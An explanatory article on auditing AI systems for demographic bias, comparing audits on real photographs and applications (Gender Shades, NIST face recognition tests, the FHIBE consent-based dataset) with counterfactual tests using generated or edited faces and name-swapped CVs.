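# Measuring AI bias with generated counterfactual inputs and with real-world data

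## What a bias audit measures and two ways to build its test data

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Companies, researchers and public agencies run these audits on software that ranks job applicants, checks passports or describes photographs. The law sometimes requires them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) highlights a New York City ordinance, in force since July 2023, that covers employers who use automated tools to classify or recommend candidates. Under the ordinance, an independent auditor must publish each group's selection rate relative to the highest group's rate.

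The word "audit" covers very different studies. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, point out that in the social sciences an audit is by definition an experiment, in which the researcher changes one thing and records the result. People who audit algorithms often compare outcomes without changing anything. Both approaches are common in audits of systems that process faces, and they need different test data.

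### One question, two designs

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of faces as "smiling" or "not smiling". Does it make more mistakes on women than on men?

An auditor can collect 1,000 photographs of women and 1,000 of men, ask people to mark who is smiling, run the classifier and count how often it disagrees with them. If it errs on 80 women and 20 men, the error rates are 8% and 2%. The group gap, meaning the difference in error rate or outcome rate between groups in a test set, is 6 percentage points. This collection is a natural dataset, meaning that the images come from the world rather than being generated for the test, and people label them by group afterwards.

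She can also build counterfactual pairs, each made of two inputs meant to be identical except for one attribute. She takes one face and makes a second version that viewers read as a man's instead of a woman's, keeping the smile, pose, lighting and background the same. Because the smile is the same, the output should be too. If it changes on 50 pairs out of 1,000, the flip rate is 5%. The flip rate can differ from the group gap because flips against women can cancel flips against men in the gap. When the system under test classifies gender itself, the right answer changes with the edit, so auditors vary something else, such as skin tone, and compare errors.

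A group comparison describes how women and men fare on a particular population of images, including the effects of any other differences between the photographs, such as the women's portraits being darker. A paired test estimates how perceived gender alone affects the output. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for wanting the causal estimate. It addresses the fairness question of whether the result would change if only the protected attribute changed, and it helps engineers decide how to fix the system. An engineer who sees high error rates on dark-skinned women may add more images of them to the training data, which could do little good if the classifier's real difficulty is with short hair.

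They also call collected datasets inadequate for measuring algorithmic bias. That seems right for questions of cause, but it is too strong as a judgment of the whole design. They themselves grant that such data give useful information about disparities within the population sampled, which is what an operator wants to know if its cameras will be used on that population.

A confounder undermines the causal reading because it varies along with the attribute under study and may be the real cause of a difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues found one in the portraits of parliamentarians used in *Gender Shades*, a well-known audit of gender classifiers. Almost no light-skinned women in the set have short hair, so an apparent effect of skin tone may be an effect of hair length.

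Gaebler and colleagues used both designs on one system. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, then compared selection rates by race and gender. The rates differed at some cut-offs, but the estimates were imprecise. The applicants may also have differed in qualifications, so the researchers could not tell from this comparison whether the model caused the differences. They then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The ratings still shifted moderately between versions of the same application, which differences in qualifications could not explain.

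### Where the paired design comes from

Social scientists developed paired testing to study human decision-makers. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, a 2002 survey by Riach and Rich, traces the method to Britain in the late 1960s, when Daniel sent matched actors to seek housing and jobs. In 1969 Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with pairs of written applications to advertised vacancies, matched on qualifications and experience. Written applications addressed an objection that critics had raised against live testers from the start. Nobody can show that two people are equal in everything an employer notices, and a tester who knows the purpose of the study may, consciously or not, help produce the expected result.

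The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2004. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, start from a confounding problem. Surveys record less about workers than employers see, so a racial gap in survey data may reflect something visible to the employer and hidden from the researcher. They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs in answer to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and assigned White-sounding or African-American-sounding names at random. Applicants with White names needed about 10 CVs to get one callback; applicants with African-American names needed about 15. (Vecchione and colleagues restate this as Black applicants being about 50% less likely to hear back. The figures imply about a third less likely.)

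Random assignment shows that the names caused the gap, but not quite that race did. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede in a footnote that they measured the effect of how a name sounds. To check how people perceived the names, they asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in birth records but didn't sound that way to many respondents.

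Later experiments were much larger. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers who test hiring software now borrow the method. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), for example, traces its design to Bertrand and Mullainathan.

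A critic of the British tests complained that the actors did not form visually comparable teams. Riach and Rich replied that some ethnic groups differ in average height and build, so a pair matched on size would be artificial, unless the researcher wanted to test for colour rather than race. Anyone who edits an image of a woman's face into a man's must likewise decide whether to change the hair, remove the makeup or add a beard.

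### Three kinds of counterfactual input

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) defines a counterfactual as a version of an input that differs in a few meaningful attributes while the rest stay fixed. Auditors of image and text systems make counterfactuals in three ways.

A generated image is made entirely by a model and shows no real person. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a face generator that turns a list of numbers into a portrait. They looked for a direction in the space of those numbers that changes one attribute, for example skin tone, and moved along it in steps to produce a series of otherwise similar faces. An auditor can use this method to produce combinations that are rare in collected photographs, such as men with long hair. A generated face has no true age or gender, so annotators have to report what they perceive,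 and their reports serve as the correct answers.

To make an edited photograph, a model changes a chosen attribute in a picture of a real person. This method is attractive because the camera, pose and background can stay the same. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that altered skin colour in real portraits. The researchers who ran it considered other attributes, such as hair length, too laborious to edit with the tools of the time.

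Text is the easiest material to control. In Shukla's example, "He is a nurse" becomes "She is a nurse", and the auditor knows every character that changed but knows less about what the change conveys. A first name can hint at social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this using mothers' education in birth records, and found little relationship between that education and callbacks. Gaebler and colleagues instead asked the language models to state the race and gender of each altered applicant, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

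### How test data can mislead

Generators and editors sometimes introduce artifacts, which are changes or flaws the auditor did not intend. When Balakrishnan and colleagues first shortened the hair on their generated faces, the faces also became more masculine, so the team had to correct the direction of the edit. This kind of artifact is a more serious problem than poor image quality because it puts a confounder back into a design meant to remove confounders.

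Cleaner edits don't close the realism gap, the difference between test inputs and the inputs a system receives in use. A sharp, evenly lit generated portrait poorly represents a photograph taken in a hurry at a border desk. Natural datasets can also differ from the images a system receives. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted how often algorithms failed to link two photographs of the same person. On police mugshots, failures were most common for Asian and American Indian faces. On lower-quality border photographs, they were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. An auditor with only one of these datasets would have named the wrong group for the other setting. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka advise anyone who runs such a system to measure its accuracy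 on its own operational images.

In measurement theory, construct validity concerns whether a test measures what people say it measures. In an example from Gaebler and colleagues, hiring software deletes names before it scores an application. A name-swap test will then find no effect, although race may still affect the score through other details in the file. The test measures only the effect of a listed name, so it can't show that the software is free of racial bias.

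Predictive validity is the extent to which a test result predicts what happens when the system is in use. Researchers classify it differently. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) treats it as one of seven components of construct validity, while *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) places it under criterion validity, the agreement of a score with an outside standard. Hiring experiments show how it can fail. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback, so a gap in callbacks understates the gap in jobs. Similarly, an auditor could perfectly isolate the effect of perceived gender on the smile classifier and still predict poorly whom it will misread through a camera in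 a dim entrance hall.

### The tasks under audit

Four tasks recur in audits that use images of people, and a finding about one does not automatically apply to the others. Grother and colleagues complain, for example, that critics of face recognition often cite two studies of gender classification, which uses different algorithms.

In attribute classification, one image goes in and a category comes out, such as "female" or "smiling". An error is a wrong category.

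In one-to-one verification, two images go in and the system decides whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. A neural network converts each face into a list of numbers, and the system compares the lists and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the pair. It can go wrong in two ways:

- A false match is the acceptance of two different people as one. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that end this way.
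- A false non-match is the rejection of two images of the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that end this way.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Most operators set one threshold for everybody, so if comparisons between different people score higher within one group, that group gets more false matches. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on photography, for example on whether the camera under-exposes dark skin, while false matches occur even between pristine portraits. A false non-match may only keep someone out of a phone until the second try, as Grother remarks in NIST's announcement of the 2019 study, but a false match lets an impostor in. In a counterfactual test of verification, an auditor who edits only one of the two photographs may change the correct answer.

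In one-to-many search, the system compares one face with a whole gallery of stored faces. If the search is a series of separate comparisons, a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 yields about 30 wrong candidates from a gallery of a million. NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently and need their own tests. The effect of false positives also depends on how the search is used. For automated uses such as aircraft boarding, NIST recommends judging accuracy at a threshold that keeps false positives rare. In a police investigation the threshold may be zero, so the system always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the person is in the gallery. Grother and colleagues observe that group differences in the algorithm's false positives then no longer matter, and the outcome depends on the officer who reads the list.

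The newest task is answering open-ended questions. A vision-language model takes images and text together, so a user can ask it what the person in a picture does for a living. Such questions have no fixed set of answers and often no correct one, so an auditor cannot simply count errors. She can compare the answers across a counterfactual pair and see, for example, that the model called the man a doctor and the woman a nurse. But she first has to decide how much two answers must differ to count as a flip, since the model may word its reply differently when asked twice about the same picture.

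## Audits on photographs of real people

In 2017 several companies sold software that classified photographed faces as "male" or "female". In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether three of these products failed more often on some groups than on others. Their audit made accuracy gaps between groups in face analysis widely known, and most later audits of natural datasets respond to it in some way.

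### Gender Shades

The test sets then in use contained few dark-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two of these sets by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set designed for geographical variety, and 86.2% of Adience, a standard set for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, about 22 out of 500, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still score above 95% on that set.

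So they built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these parliaments had many women and because the three African and three Nordic countries lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Parliamentarians are also public figures, and governments post their portraits under permissive licences. The resulting set was much more balanced: 21.3% darker women, 25.0% darker men, 23.3% lighter women and 30.3% lighter men.

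Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled the portraits by gender and skin type. They judged gender from the person's name, title and appearance. For skin type they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and is used by dermatologists to judge skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. They then pooled types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", because skin type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one.

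In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. These are the shares of each group that the systems misclassified:

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them shares of the predictions and not of the people. The published totals only add up if they are shares of the people, so the names of two measures seem to have changed places.)

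Overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, gave little indication that errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Separate breakdowns by gender and by skin type would also have been misleading. Face++ did no worse on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so its entire skin-type gap came from its results for women.

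Poor photography could in principle have produced the gap, because nearly all the lighter-skinned people came from Europe, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, who include both lighter and darker people and whose portraits have consistent lighting and pose. The difference in error rate between darker women and lighter men went from 20.8 to 23.8 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 36.0 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 31.5 for IBM. On these figures, differences between the parliaments' photographs explain none of the gap for Microsoft and Face++ and less than a tenth of it for IBM. The subset has only 64 lighter men and 27 lighter women, so the individual rates are rough, but error rates of 24% to 36% for darker women and almost zero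 for lighter men are too far apart to be due to chance.

This check does not show which characteristics of the darker women led to the classifiers' errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. Hair length is one possible cause, and restricting the test to one country does not equalise it. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a standard classifier on each of two public face datasets and tested both versions on a replica of the parliamentary benchmark, so the gap is not limited to the three commercial products. On generated faces, however, they found effects of hair length and age but no similar effect of skin tone.

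### The retest

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second run of the benchmark in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The second audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named. Their error rates on darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%, about the same as the named companies' rates a year earlier.

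The contrast suggests that publicity, more than general progress in the field, led the named companies to act, although two companies are a small comparison group. It is harder to tell how much the products improved, because the retest used the same 1,270 portraits, which every vendor knew about by then. A company that had made its classifier better on dark-skinned women in all kinds of photographs would get the same result as one that had added many formal portraits to its training data.

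### NIST's tests of face recognition

A gender classifier's errors are weak evidence about errors in face recognition. NIST tests face recognition directly, on a scale that academics cannot match, because it holds millions of government photographs. Its 2019 study, by Grother and colleagues, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The study included one-to-one comparisons of people from 24 countries, and false match rates for people from East Africa were as much as 100 times a baseline.

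The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, objected that such ratios sound worse than they are. Outside Somalia, nearly all the country comparisons gave false match rates below 1%. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quotes an example in which an algorithm falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but the rate for Black women was still only 0.1%. This is a fair point about unlocking a phone but a poor one about searches, where small error rates add up over a large gallery. When NIST ran one-to-many searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots, it found more false positives for African American women, which can lead to false accusations.

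The trade body also pointed out that anyone may submit an algorithm and that vendors are unlikely to sell the worst ones. The evidence partly supports this argument. In the same mugshot test, some algorithms showed no such disparity, and those with the least disparity were also among the most accurate. An average over 189 submissions is therefore very weak evidence about the product a particular airport has bought.

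NIST still runs its evaluation, and developers keep submitting new algorithms. For the one-to-one tables, which it updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall. It then computes the false match rate for each of 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The two people in each comparison share all three characteristics, because otherwise most comparisons would be easy, such as an old man against a young woman, and the average would hide the difficult cases.

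The spread between groups can still be very large. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025, reports that an algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

For one-to-many search, NIST built a gallery of about 350,000 people from border-crossing photographs and searched it with better-quality photographs from visa-style applications. It measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a candidate scoring above the threshold. NIST set the threshold so that this rate was 0.2% for Eastern European women. In the slides' examples, each of which describes a single algorithm and not an average, the rate was about 200 times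 higher for East Asian women and about 19 times higher for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

These ratios depend partly on how many people from each group were in the gallery, because a bigger group offers more chances of a false match. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each group's rate by its number in the gallery approximates the false match rate between two of its members. The 200-fold difference for East Asian women then falls to about 60-fold, while the 19-fold difference for West African women rises to about 50-fold.

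An operator needs to run the calculation the other way. If p_i is the number of searches for people from group i who are not enrolled, g_j is the number of people from group j in the gallery, and F_ij is the false match rate between the two groups, then

expected false positives = the sum, over all i and j, of p_i × F_ij × g_j.

In NIST's worked example the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two women match falsely once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and a woman and a man never. A thousand searches for each sex then produce about 200 false positives among women and 8 among men. The women are a fifth of the gallery and suffer 96% of the errors. (The formula assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons, which isn't true of every product.)

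Across the leading algorithms, NIST finds more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though there are exceptions to each pattern. Differences in false negatives are much smaller. Some developers have reduced their gaps between groups since 2019. NIST tests age estimation separately, and disparities seem to be shrinking among the newest algorithms there too, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (May 2026).

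### A collection made with consent

The people in government photographs often never agreed to take part in a test, and nobody paid them. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) set out to show that an auditor could avoid these problems. The Sony AI team's collection, FHIBE, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

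Three commercial data vendors recruited the participants online. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, since the consent forms were in English. Each could submit up to ten photographs of themselves, including old ones. The team barred the vendors from offering rewards for recruiting friends because it feared people would feel pressured to join. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median participant received 12 times that minimum. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money.

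Participants supplied most of the labels themselves. They gave their age, ancestry, skin tone and hairstyle, and described the scene and what they were doing in it. The team asked for pronouns instead of gender identity, which people may prefer to keep private, and for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. Hired annotators marked only what anyone can see in the image, such as the outline of the body and the angle of the head.

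Xiang and colleagues then tested ready-made models on eight tasks, from finding a face in a picture to verifying identity. Models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, on lighter skin and on Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, on darker skin and on African ancestry. The pattern was far from uniform. Of two face detectors, one did worst on men of African ancestry with fairly light skin (type II), while the other did best on women of that ancestry and skin type and worst on darker-skinned men of European ancestry. ("Men" and "women" here stand for people who use "he" and "she".)

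They also report that disparities were largest between groups defined by several attributes at once. This is probably true, but their method exaggerates how much larger those disparities are. For each attribute or combination of attributes, they picked the pair of groups with the largest statistically significant difference. Combining attributes produces more and smaller groups, which widens the largest gap by chance alone. Their correction for multiple tests reduces false positives but does not prevent them from overstating the size of real gaps.

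The team also tested CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures. Both are vision-language models well behind the current ones. Given a choice of captions, CLIP picked a gender-neutral one for 69% of the men and 38% of the women, and it often got the gender of long-haired men wrong. When asked what crime the person in the picture had committed, BLIP-2 generally answered, though the question has no right answer. Its replies were toxic more often for men, people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry.

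CLIP also labelled pictures of people of African or Asian ancestry "rural" more often. This alone is weak evidence of bias, since more of those participants may have been photographed in the countryside. A second test, in which the researchers blacked out the person but kept the background, is more convincing. With the person hidden, CLIP was better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones. Seeing a person evidently made CLIP more likely to choose "outdoors", and the effect was strongest for people of African ancestry.

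FHIBE's great strength is the variety of its photographs, which come from 785 camera models, were taken in different kinds of weather and light, and show people lying down, hugging or half hidden. This variety can expose problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, and much of the difference came from grey and white beards. An auditor using counterfactual pairs would have found this only if she had thought to edit beards.

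### Separating the group from what comes with it

The beard is also a confounder, and FHIBE's detailed labels let researchers look for others. For each task, Xiang and colleagues trained simple statistical models, mainly decision trees, to predict from the labels how well a system would do on a given photograph. They then checked whether the features that mattered most were more common in one group.

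One of the face detectors, for instance, did worse on men, and a lack of visible hair was an important factor. Among men this usually meant baldness, which made the face harder to detect. Fewer women had no visible hair, and most of those wore close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. In face verification, three well-known models were less accurate for women, which the team attributed to women's hairstyles varying more between photographs. They conclude that developers should make models robust to changes in hairstyle before collecting more pictures of women. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Measuring how much of the gap hair explains would require comparing accuracy for women and men whose hair had changed equally between the two photographs.

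They came closer to such a comparison in person detection, where the system only has to detect that a person is in the picture. Models did better on darker skin in FHIBE and on lighter skin in FACET, an earlier fairness dataset, so the choice of dataset would have reversed an audit's finding. For one detector, the number of visible body points, such as elbows and knees, was a significant factor. When the team kept only photographs with most of the body in view, they found no statistically significant difference between skin tones. Partly hidden bodies may therefore account for most of this gap, although a smaller sample also makes any real difference harder to detect.

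Photo quality affects false non-matches most. The causes NIST cites include poor exposure and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people. Critics say NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST answers that the gaps in false match rates appear even in excellent portraits, so bad photography cannot be their main cause. It blames training data that lack diversity and developers who do not train for equal false match rates. Worse photographs could widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody fully understands this effect yet.

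A gap is still harmful even when a confounder explains it. If verification fails more often for women because they change their hair more, women still get locked out more often. Engineers can use the explanation to decide what to fix, but users benefit only once someone fixes it.

### Small groups and doubtful labels

When an auditor divides collected photographs by several attributes, few are left in each group. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and the median combination has nine images, so a single extra error moves its error rate by 11 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues sensibly left groups with fewer than ten people out of their comparisons, so the rarest combinations are not audited. The parliamentary benchmark has the same weakness. Only about eight of its 609 European members are darker-skinned women, too few to tell whether they fare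 differently from darker-skinned women in Africa.

The demographic labels are also less reliable than the error rates calculated from them suggest. The Fitzpatrick scale uses three of its six skin types for people perceived as white, leaving only three for everyone else. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead. It selects countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes France, Britain and the United States. About 0.2% of the people in its search gallery are recorded as male in one photograph and female in another, because of a change in what they reported or a typing error.

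Self-reports avoid the annotator's guesswork, but vendors paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, and some contributors apparently submitted pictures of somebody else. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, which more often showed older people, lighter skin and ancestry from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The team then checked 400 of the remaining participants at random and found pictures of 14 of them online, which suggests that about 3.5% of the participants left in the set were doubtful.

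Auditors also have to decide whose label counts as correct. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that a face classifier predicts how a casual observer would describe the person, so observers' reports are the proper standard. That makes sense for measuring how well the system does what its makers trained it to do. But a woman whom the software classifies as a man has a complaint even if most annotators would have made the same mistake, and her own account of her gender is the better standard for measuring that harm.

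### Whose faces, and on what terms

Members of parliament are mostly middle-aged people who sat for a professional photographer. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out, for example, that the Scandinavians and Africans among them do not represent white and Black Americans. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged choosing easy photographs and expected more errors on ordinary ones. FHIBE's photographs are closer to everyday ones, but people who know that a stranger will inspect their pictures tend to send clear ones. Its subjects are nearer the camera and the centre of the frame than people in photographs collected from the web, and for many tasks the models scored higher on FHIBE than on web collections. On a standard measure of visual diversity, where higher scores mean more variety, FHIBE scores 70, compared with 29 and 42 for two earlier datasets collected with consent and between 86 and 151 for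 three web collections.

The system under test may also have been trained on the public photographs used to audit it. Anyone can copy portraits from a parliament's website, and none of the three companies in *Gender Shades* disclosed its training data. If a company had trained its system on some of those portraits, the audit would understate the system's errors on other, similar people. Sony's terms forbid training on FHIBE, except for tools that reduce bias. To protect people who had not consented, the team also removed every participant for whom its automated search found a picture online. This makes it less likely that a model had already been trained on the faces that remain.

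Many older collections are no longer available. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) checked 16 large face-recognition training sets in *Beyond Real Faces* and found that the original distributors no longer offered ten of them. The makers had typically taken the pictures from the web without asking, which conflicts with European data protection law and an Illinois law on biometric data. Xiang and colleagues compared their own dataset with 27 others, seven of which the makers had withdrawn. IJB-A, one of the two sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, has also been discontinued, so nobody can properly repeat that part of their work. Copies of withdrawn sets still circulate, and models trained on them are still in use. Two of the three verification models that Sony's team tested were trained on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, one of the withdrawn collections.

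Replacing such sets with photographs used with consent is expensive. The Sony team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and discarded almost two-thirds of them, over 5,800 because of faulty consent or copyright forms. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost around $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 per photograph in the final set, excluding the salaries of the 25 people who worked on it.

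## Experiments on generated faces

In the parliamentary portraits, darker-skinned women had short hair more often than lighter-skinned women did, so either skin tone or hair length could have caused the classifiers' errors. More photographs of the same kind would not reveal which one did. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by generating faces in which skin tone, hair length and gender vary independently. They call each set of matched faces a transect.

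### Building the faces

The team used StyleGAN2, a generator trained on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. StyleGAN2 turns lists of numbers into portraits. The possible lists make up its latent space, and the team had to find the direction in this space that changes each attribute.

They generated 5,000 random faces and hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate them for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake the picture looked. Five people rated each attribute of each face. Labelling the faces with an existing classifier would have cost almost nothing, but if the classifier had learned to associate short hair with men, that association would have passed into the directions.

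For each attribute, the team then fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the face's coordinates in the latent space. The model defines a flat boundary in that space, for example between faces that people see as men's and faces that they see as women's. The rating changes fastest in the direction perpendicular to this boundary.

These directions overlap, which is why shortening the hair at first made the faces more masculine. The team corrected this by removing from each direction any part that also changed the other ratings. The corrected hair direction is at right angles to the original directions for gender, skin colour and the other rated features, so moving along it doesn't change the predicted ratings for those features. The correction depends on how accurate the linear predictions are, and it doesn't control for features that nobody rated.

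To make a transect, the researchers moved a random point to where the boundaries for skin colour, hair length and gender meet, which gives a face that is intermediate in all three. From there they stepped both ways along each corrected direction to produce the eight combinations of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and a man's or a woman's face. They built 1,000 transects, or 8,000 images.

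People then rated every new image in the same way, bringing the total to about 520,000 ratings. The work took about ten hours and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents a rating. The team used the new ratings as the correct answers. If the team had asked for a woman's face and the raters saw a man's, the image counted as a man's face, so the edits didn't have to work every time.

The team discarded images that looked fake and those that raters placed near the middle of the scale for gender, skin colour or hair length. This left 5,713 images, or 5,335 after the team also removed children and teenagers, because members of parliament are adults. The removals left hundreds of the sets of eight incomplete, and the team analysed the remaining images as individual faces instead of comparing each with its counterparts. The study is therefore closer to a well-balanced group comparison than to a strict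 paired test.

### The average treatment effect

The study estimates what statisticians call an average treatment effect. Here it is the average change in a classifier's error if one attribute were switched on for every face and everything else stayed the same. If attributes were spread over the faces perfectly at random, a subtraction would be enough:

effect of attribute j = (average error on faces with j) − (average error on faces without j)

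A classifier that misreads 9% of dark-skinned faces and 6% of the others would give an estimate of 3 percentage points. Generated faces are not perfectly balanced, however, so the team adjusted for the other attributes with a regression:

e_i = β_0 + β_1 x_i1 + β_2 x_i2 + … + ε_i

Here e_i is the classifier's error on face i, x_ij is 1 if the face has attribute j and 0 if it doesn't, and ε_i is the part of the error that the attributes don't explain. The coefficient β_j estimates the effect of attribute j with the others held fixed. If dark-skinned faces have short hair more often, the regression can still separate the effects of skin tone and hair length, because some dark-skinned faces have longer hair and some light-skinned faces have short hair. Since an error lies between 0 and 1, the team used the logistic version of this model, in which β_j is the change in the logarithm of the odds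 of an error, so a coefficient of 0.7 means that the attribute roughly doubles the odds.

Balakrishnan and colleagues name three conditions for reading β_j as a causal effect. The attributes' effects must add up as the formula assumes, the regression must include every attribute that matters, and it must leave out anything that attribute j itself changes, because the regression would attribute part of j's effect to it. Their own analysis may violate the last condition, because it includes makeup and facial hair alongside gender. If making a face more feminine also adds lipstick, the regression attributes some of the effect of gender to makeup.

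### What the two kinds of data showed

The team had trained one of their two gender classifiers on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be racially balanced. Both classifiers had shown the *Gender Shades* pattern on the parliamentary portraits, with the highest error rates for dark-skinned women.

On the generated faces, both still made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on women with longer hair. But among faces of the same gender and hair length, skin tone made no consistent difference. In the regression, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, and the effect of skin tone was negligible.

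The authors conclude that an engineer should add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, as well as children and possibly older people. The results support adding short-haired women but not long-haired men, because hair length hardly affected the errors on men. The authors suspect that an effect was masked because the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which gave the classifier an extra clue. That is plausible, but they would need to test the classifier on long-haired men without beards to show it.

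### Recolouring real photographs

Two years earlier, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), a team mostly from IBM Research, had tested the effect of skin tone without a face generator. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, they assembled a near-copy of the parliamentary benchmark, with 1,204 portraits, and changed the skin tone in the photographs. They needed to change only the brightness, because they had noticed that light and dark skin in these portraits differ almost entirely in brightness rather than colour.

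Skin was lightened or darkened in two ways. The simpler method adds or subtracts a fixed amount of brightness, which is fast but often looks wrong. The other, optimal transport, adjusts the whole range of skin brightness to match that of a lighter or darker person. The results look more natural, but each image took up to a minute, so this method was used for fewer versions of each face.

Muthukumar and colleagues ran the altered images through IBM's commercial classifier, which at the time was correct for 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and 98.5% of the light-skinned women. Lightening the skin of the 212 dark-skinned women corrected only 5 errors with the simple method and 9 with optimal transport. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the simple method and 2 with optimal transport. They conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

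That claim is a little too strong. The classifier had misclassified only about 35 dark-skinned women, so the more realistic method corrected about a quarter of the errors. Most of the gap remained, which still rules out skin tone as the main cause.

They then looked at hair length. Of 33 dark-skinned women whom the classifier labeled as men, 29 had short hair. It correctly classified 75% of short-haired and 92% of long-haired dark-skinned women, compared with 90% and 99.5% of light-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women (72%) than the light-skinned women (46%). On these figures, giving both groups the same mix of hair lengths would reduce the accuracy gap from about 15 percentage points to about 11, so hair length accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

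(The 46% is hard to square with the finding of Balakrishnan and colleagues that almost no light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair. The teams must have drawn the line between short and long in very different places.)

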